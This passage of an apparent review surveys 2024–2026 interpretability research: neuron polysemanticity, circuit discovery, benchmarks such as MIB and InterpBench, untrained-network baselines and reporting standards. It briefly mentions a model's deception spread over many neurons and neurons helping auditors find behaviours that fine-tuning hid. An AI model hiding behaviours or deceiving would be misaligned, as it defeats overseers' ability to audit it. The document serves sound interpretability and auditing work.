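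Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

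A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be interpreted individually. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, a dense model used as a control.

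## Whether real networks are tangled as the toy model suggests

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed superposition had mixed up the neurons of real networks. Their evidence was a few examples from one image network and very low ratings of neurons in language models. Several teams re-examined this evidence in 2026.

### The older evidence

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which superposition seemed to form from one layer to the next. The first layer had a neuron that detected cars, and the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph, so the network could apparently save neurons by storing the car signal in the dog detectors and recovering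 it later.

The last layer of InceptionV1 looked worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Studies of language models in 2023 also found few. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, using an automated method, found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

A low rating can mean that a neuron groups its inputs arbitrarily, or that the rater failed to see what the inputs have in common. None of these studies could separate the two.

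### Rereading the image network

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that both examples had ordinary explanations. The cat-and-car neuron, he says, detects V shapes. A Chinese news report on his essay, by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that excite the neuron, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation.

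The original researchers had generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur to the images. Cammarata's team instead constrained the generated images to activate the neuron much as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses it most. The flames and water jets are the best evidence for the new interpretation, since they contain neither cats nor cars.

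The team traced gradients and removed connections in the car circuit, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera. A car seen from the front activates them, and they pass the signal to later neurons for both cars and dogs. The superposition account also requires some later neuron to read the particular combination of dog neurons that stands for a car, but Cammarata reports that none does. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

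Cammarata attributes the incoherent last layer to the architecture. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata trained a version with these improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

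高 describes a harsher test that cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the layer. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two detected circles.

This contradicts the toy model less than it may seem to. When dimensions were very scarce, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also merged correlated features, and curves at neighbouring angles are obvious candidates for merging. The concepts in a late layer of a language model may be much harder to combine, and compressing an early layer of an image network can't show whether they are.

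Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses as offshoots of old ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked its least readable neurons, which likewise acquired new responses related to their old ones.

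A short chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts, so an explanation made up after training for why a neuron responds to both would be weak evidence. Following the neuron during training is better, since it shows the order in which the responses appeared. If networks packed concepts arbitrarily, a neuron's new responses should usually be unrelated to its old ones.

### Poles and the 90% estimate

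For language models, Cammarata's headline estimate counts poles instead of neurons. In many recent transformers, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the (rescaled) residual stream and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If g · x is 4, the gate's value is about 3.93. The activation is then 11.8 if u · x is 3, and −11.8 if u · x is −3. The neuron adds a times a fixed output vector w to the stream, so it pushes the stream along w in one case and in the opposite direction in the other. Each sign of the activation is a pole, and the two poles can respond to quite different inputs.

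In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The result depends on whether we count poles or neurons. If 90% of poles had one job, and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs in total.

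The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers have to decide whether each neuron has one job or several, and whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. Errors in the tools can also lower the estimate. The software listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next.

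Cammarata estimates from small samples that, when only strong activations are considered, closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata treats this figure as a rough guide, which seems right. The rater in Bricken and colleagues' study judged examples of every strength, which is a stricter test. The low scores of 2023 and the high scores of 2026 therefore come from different standards as well as different models and tools.

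### Measuring what neurons do

Other studies don't depend on whether a neuron's inputs look alike. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a circuit needs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which it has to continue with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked components by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They ablated everything outside the circuit to measure the circuit's faithfulness, then ablated the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour.

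About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, a result comparable to that of SAE features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. First, researchers had measured the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. The individual numbers in that vector have no special meaning, and switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual ranking method took ten backward passes. Replacing it with one that holds the non-linear parts of the model fixed and takes a single pass closed the rest of the gap.

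They also traced how the model answers a question that requires it to find a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer. Neither result shows that a neuron has only one function, since a neuron with five unrelated functions could belong to five small circuits.

Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. An automated description of those inputs didn't mention "John".

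Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, though many kinds of text could still activate the same neuron at different times. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a label for a neuron's output may not need revising from layer to layer.

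Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran the broadest set of tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer is divided into smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

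Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They report that some neurons are polysemantic, but that these had few modes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

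| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Stand in for the neuron, token by token, where it is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing it |
| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with Colorado. The second is harder but covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, and the 2.9% result partly supports them. But a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to undoing nearly three quarters of training. That conversion can't be carried over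 to a model as different as Qwen's, but it is a reason not to treat 2.9% as negligible.

### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without separate experts), and asked what share of its neurons each has to keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high:

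| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study is pseudonymous and was announced on a forum where its authors had not posted before, so it deserves less weight than work from a team with a track record. But the measurement is simple and the models are public, so anyone can check it.

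The result could hold even if every neuron had a single function. It concerns how much work would remain after all the neurons were labeled. Around 200 neurons may control the choice between "has" and "have", but explaining nearly everything a large model predicts at one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

inneratom-ai also question how far the mixture-of-experts result generalises. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. A simple clustering of the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. The authors had not yet run this check on the model that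 Goodfire used, where they think the router depends much less on which token it receives.

A different complaint is that all such results depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous post, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate strange behaviour, so explanations should hold up on strange inputs. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause glitches, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Work from 2021, cited by Shone and Dunlap, had already found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The text that Goodfire's agents wrote goes beyond the sampled corpus, but it can only confirm a neuron's known meaning, not reveal an unexpected one.

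### Overlap in the residual stream

People who argue about whether networks are "clean" are often answering different questions. One is whether the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions. Another is whether an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. A third, which the first two don't settle, is whether neurons are good units for explaining a model. As the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests, evidence about neurons isn't enough to tell whether the whole network is clean.

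The case for superposition in the residual stream is strong, and readable neurons arguably make it stronger. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and a large model has dozens of such layers, all writing to the same stream. Unless a great many of these neurons write the same thing, their output directions have to overlap.

Turner, Wu and Batson make a related argument in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), which appeared two months before Cammarata's essay. They expect the stream to produce interference weights even between perfectly identified features. They also hold that neurons are polysemantic, but their point about the stream doesn't depend on that. Anthropic researchers had seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

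Asking whether real networks are tangled in this way assumes that features are directions, which *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) disputes. If they were, making a vector longer should strengthen one concept, and adding two vectors should combine two concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on its length, and a pair of vectors that each produce one task but together produce an unrelated third. Hewitt found these vectors through training, so they may be nothing like the activations that ordinary text produces, but they show that a model can respond to a direction very non-linearly. If that is common, counting directions will give the wrong number of features.

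### Overlap among neurons

The toy model's bottleneck had no activation function, which makes it a better analogy for the residual stream than for neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the stream but not among the neurons of a typical well-trained model without capacity to spare. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Superposition everywhere would also create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more neurons than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer live components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers were computing many more features than they have neurons, one would expect more live components than neurons.

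A language model knows more facts than it has neurons, but each neuron could still have its own meaning if the model stores facts in combinations of neurons. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and each neuron can take part in many of them, as the "John" neuron does for the Gospel and the password cracker. Shone and Dunlap found something like this. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

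Whether such a scheme is superposition depends on how "feature" is defined. The layer represents more features than it has neurons if each fact is a feature, but not necessarily if the features are the concepts that make up the facts. The 2026 studies provide good evidence against *arbitrary* packing in the models they tested, at least where neurons are strongly active. They provide much less evidence about weak activations, and the toy absolute-value network shows that training can produce polysemantic neurons in the right conditions.

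### Neurons as units of explanation

Well before the superposition hypothesis, DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks and found that readable neurons, those with an obvious preference such as "cat neurons", mattered no more than the confusing ones. Anyone who studied only the readable neurons would have missed much of what those networks did. This is less of a problem if nearly all neurons turn out to be readable.

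Neurons also have a practical advantage over learned features. They are part of the model, so a circuit made of them needs no extra training and has no error terms. 高 reports that Cammarata found that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, features did better than neurons, though in a one-layer language model.

Sceptics mostly object to what Cammarata infers from all this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several of them, from reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading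 models. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that percentage, but the underlying distinction between labelling neurons and understanding how they work together is sound. Labels for neurons are like a list of the variables in a program, which doesn't show how the program combines them. A plan or a deception might involve thousands of neurons with unremarkable labels over many tokens.

The labels may be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained steering vectors when used for steering, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

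## Testing the methods against known answers and chance

Researchers who explain part of a language model usually have nothing to check the explanation against, because nobody knows how the model works. A circuit that recovers 87% of a behaviour may be close to the model's true mechanism, or the test may be easy to pass. Some researchers have therefore tried the methods on networks they built with a known mechanism, and others have tried them on cases where there should be nothing to find.

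### Planted circuits

A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so researchers can tell from the program which parts of the network matter. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, compiled transformers look little like trained ones. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition.

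Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. Training rewarded the network for giving the right answers, for producing the output the program predicts when an assigned part's activation was replaced with its activation from another input, and for keeping its output unchanged when any other part's activation was replaced. An earlier training method lacked the last requirement, and it produced networks in which supposedly irrelevant parts still affected the output. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 run compiled programs and one contains a simplified version of the IOI circuit, which chooses between two names.

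In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. Their models also responded more like ordinary ones than Tracr's did when the researchers removed the parts that the pruning algorithm ACDC had rejected. But these models are very small, and each runs a single algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. With mean ablation, only the parts inside the planted circuit mattered, but with zero ablation, some parts outside it did too.

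Gupta and colleagues graded each method by having it rank all of a model's connections. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC and EAP-IG did best on 16 of the models, with no significant difference between them. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. It relies on gradients, which were very small in these models, possibly because they were trained until they scored perfectly on every test. The failure may therefore be due to how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on leading ones. EAP doesn't fit that argument well, because it later did well on ordinary language models.

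Even when a circuit is planted, which connections count as correct can depend on the ablation method. One Tracr program calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection gives its attention head only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. This explains ACDC's poor results with resampling on two Tracr models. Conmy and colleagues had graded it, and two other methods that relied on resampling, against a list of correct connections based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for the list as well, and made all three methods work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

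### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every prompt has fixed counterparts for patching, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

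One half of the benchmark scores circuits. Researchers can make a circuit look better by choosing a convenient size, so MIB tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Let m be the logit difference, N the whole model, ∅ the model with everything ablated, and C_k the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. Then

f(C_k) = (m(C_k) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

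A distance of 0 means that the circuit matches the model's logit difference at every size. Some of the results were:

| Method | Planted IOI circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen2.5 (distance) | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
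| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Selecting whole components did badly because including one brings in all its outgoing connections. Surprisingly, patching (second row) did far worse than EAP outside GPT-2 small, even though patching measures each connection's effect exactly and EAP only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may poorly predict the effect of removing many together.

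Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The method selects part of an activation vector, and the benchmark tests that part with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search succeeded 77% of the time for this variable in Gemma 2, averaged over layers. Selecting individual numbers from the vector succeeded 63% of the time, selecting SAE features 51%, and swapping the whole vector 44%.

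SAE features were generally no better than the raw numbers across the MIB benchmark. This is a serious problem for a method meant to find the units a model computes with. However, alignment search had the advantage of being trained on the variable it had to find. Researchers also mostly use SAEs to find features that nobody has thought of yet, which the benchmark doesn't test.

It also lacks a known answer for most of these variables. No method found convincing evidence that the models store the digit carried in an addition. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form the methods can't read, and the scores don't show which.

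### Circuits compared with random ones

A circuit may also score well because almost any subnetwork of its size would. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through statistical tests. Two came from Tracr. Two came from GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and the one that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The others came from toy transformers, one an induction circuit and one for completing the documentation of Python functions. There were three strict tests:

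- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the last two, the Python circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. The equivalence test is very harsh because it counts only whether the circuit or the model does better, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail.

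A milder test gave a better result. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so chance does not plausibly explain their scores. But both were larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's connections and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

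They also found a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does. When they used corrupted prompts, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This shouldn't happen if damage measures how much of the mechanism is in the circuit. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

### Features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the features a method finds there score as well as those it finds in a trained network, the score isn't evidence of learning. A comparison case like this is called a null model, and researchers had already used one to test saliency maps.

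Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, giving the copies random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with random noise, using new noise every time the token occurred.

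For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on examples of text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether other examples had the right tokens marked. In the largest Pythia model, scores on this task overlapped for trained and random weights across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. Standard measures of reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random weights. The scores separated trained from random weights better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

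It may seem odd that a random network has interpretable features at all. One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, but in new directions, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random layers make activations sparser, but couldn't tell which effect matters more.

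The features did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score for descriptions does not establish that the features reflect learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The result does not cover evidence from interventions, such as steering a model with a feature.

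### How the score is calculated

The IOI circuit's score changed with the method of ablation, but a circuit's score can also depend on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. In an invented example with two prompts, the model favours the right name by 4.0 on one and 0.5 on the other, and the circuit favours it by 3.0 and 1.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2.25/2.25, or 100%, of the model's logit difference. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on one prompt and 300% on the other, for an average of 187.5%.

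Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap for the real IOI circuit, and on a few prompts the recovery reached tens of thousands of per cent. The score also rose when they averaged activations over more sentences, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same circuit.

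### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the unstable percentage often fails even to rank circuits in the right order. They suggest this happens because isolating a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, an effect they call context distortion.

An invented model shows how it could work. The model's logit difference between two names is g × s + w. The main signal s is 3 when the first name is right and −3 when the second is. A weaker cue, w, is 1 or −1 in the same way. The switch g is always 1. When the first name is right, the logit difference is therefore 4. Now compare two circuits of the same size, one that keeps only s and one that keeps only w:

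| Treatment of the excluded parts | Circuit keeping s | Circuit keeping w |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from a prompt where the second name is right | 2 (right) | −2 (wrong) |
| Set to zero | 0 (no preference) | 1 (right) |
| Set to zero, except g, which keeps its normal value | 3 (right) | 1 (right) |

Most of the model's answer comes from s, and under resampling only the circuit that keeps s always gets the answer right. Zero ablation turns off g, the switch that s depends on, so the other circuit comes closer to the model's answer of 4. Restoring g makes the circuit that keeps s the closer one again.

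Geng and colleagues looked for such reversals in 14 tasks, four of them in pretrained language models and ten in models from InterpBench. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the model. A pair of equally large circuits counted as misranked if the one with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness. Among circuits that automatic methods had found in the pretrained models, these shares of pairs were misranked:

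| Method that found the circuits | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so some of these scores were barely better than chance for ranking circuits from the same method. Two other common measures of faithfulness had similar problems.

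The misranking rates look less alarming with resampling because the errors were small. In a misranked pair, the preferred circuit matched the model's answers only about one to two percentage points less often than the other circuit. Each prompt was run with three replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this is a difference of about three to six answers in 300. Many of the pairs were close to tied. The errors could be much larger with zero ablation, averaging 11.75 points for circuits from subnetwork probing.

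A small difference in probability can also reverse the answer without a distorted context, as when the model gives a name 51% and the circuit gives it 49%. The behavioural test runs the circuit with resampled activations, so it doesn't show what the circuit does in the undisturbed model. However, the known circuits from InterpBench matched their models' answers at least 97% of the time, which supports the test.

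To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least half a point and restored some of the signals from the intact model. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the order on new prompts. This worked for 96 pairs. For 60 of them, it was enough to restore signals at about 5% of the places where they enter. This is good evidence that context can cause these errors, but with so many attempts, it would help to know how often the same search spoils an order that was already correct.

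### More than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), argue that there may be no single right explanation of a behaviour, because several distinct circuits or abstract descriptions can match it equally well. This matters for the tests described so far, which depend on there being one right explanation.

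Redundancy is the simplest way this can happen. Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One method is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether a is 1 without b, or b is 1 without a. If the network used both methods and added the results, either method alone could look faithful, though a completeness test would reveal the other.

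A harder problem arises when the same activations support several descriptions. To test a description with interchange interventions, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to the description's variables. A flexible mapping can do the work that it credits to the network. Suppose, in another invented case, a layer simply stores its three inputs, and later layers multiply them. Someone claims that the layer has already computed the product of the first two. They map the stored numbers (a, b, c) to (ab, b, c), swap the first entry, and map back:

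1. On the input (1, 2, 3), the mapped values are (2, 2, 3).
2. On the input (4, 5, 6), they are (20, 5, 6).
3. Putting the 20 into the first input's values gives (20, 2, 3), which maps back to (10, 2, 3).
4. The later layers output 10 × 2 × 3 = 60.

The claim predicts 4 × 5 × 3, which is also 60. It passes the test even though the mapping, not the network, did the multiplication at that layer. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, almost any claim can be made to pass this way. Lan and colleagues, citing theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025), say that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative.

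Requiring a linear mapping would rule out this example, but it would also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. This trade-off already arises in practice. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, non-linear methods substantially improved results in finding MIB's variables. They may have found variables that linear methods miss, or their mappings may have done some of the computing. Running them on untrained networks would help distinguish these explanations.

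Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the idea of a single target in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network's internal computation is itself an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should judge an explanation by how closely its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, and not just by whether its outputs match. They also want explanations to compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand and predict it. These requirements rule out many rival explanations. But comparing intermediate steps with activations again requires some mapping between them, so researchers still need a basis for limiting which mappings are allowed.

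One can also accept more than one explanation of the same network. Two descriptions of a computer program can both be correct if one is more detailed, and a person can use either to predict the program's output. Geng and colleagues similarly judge circuits by their behaviour on new prompts, which allows for several good circuits. On this view, an explanation is acceptable if it predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after new interventions. I see no conflict between this standard and the results above, but it is hard to meet, because explanations that agree on every prompt tested so far may disagree on the next one.

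### Proposed standards

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method along five dimensions and report all of them, including the unfavourable ones:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect |
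| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when they are removed |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a head lowers performance by 6 points on the target and 1 point on each of two controls, its specificity is 6/8, or 0.75. The first-layer head in Qwen2.5 whose removal ruins both IOI and factual recall would score much lower, which would be a reason not to call it part of an IOI mechanism.

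The proposal would make selective reporting harder, but its measures of necessity and sufficiency would still depend on what replaces the missing activations. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. The baselines they suggest include random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, and Heap and colleagues' results are a reason to add untrained networks.

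Lan and colleagues include random models among their suggested checks, along with scrambled labels and shuffled weights. Their main proposal is a shared platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a published claim at any time. These could expose conflicts between studies earlier, but they often end up in forum posts and private messages. Lan and colleagues begin with the rival accounts of group multiplication, which both passed peer review before a third study found each to be partly right. They also want the platform to let guidelines develop from checks that prove useful. They cite a precedent in biology, where a common standard sets out the minimum information researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity.

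The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. In the Tracr case, such a record could have linked the low scores of three methods to a list of correct connections that assumed zero ablation. The platform would work only if researchers took the time to contribute. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

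## Progress reports and tests of practical use

Some research teams regularly publish their failed attempts and small corrections in their own progress reports. In each issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a similar series, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, for findings that it didn't think would make a paper.

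### What the reports contain

The July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* opens with an essay by Olah on the obstacles to understanding a whole network. Olah wrote that superposition would have been the most important one a year earlier. Researchers had since made so much progress on it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Olah listed five further obstacles, and thought that researchers could work on them in parallel. The final challenge after those would be to understand the network itself.

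Another essay in the issue estimates how many features SAEs were missing. A dictionary of 13 million features for Claude included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also stored information about individual coffee shops and street corners. If each neighbourhood has a hundred such places, a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare to find. Olah called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks. The estimate assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature. A model that stores facts in combinations of broader concepts, as Shone and Dunlap's later work on neurons suggests, would need far fewer.

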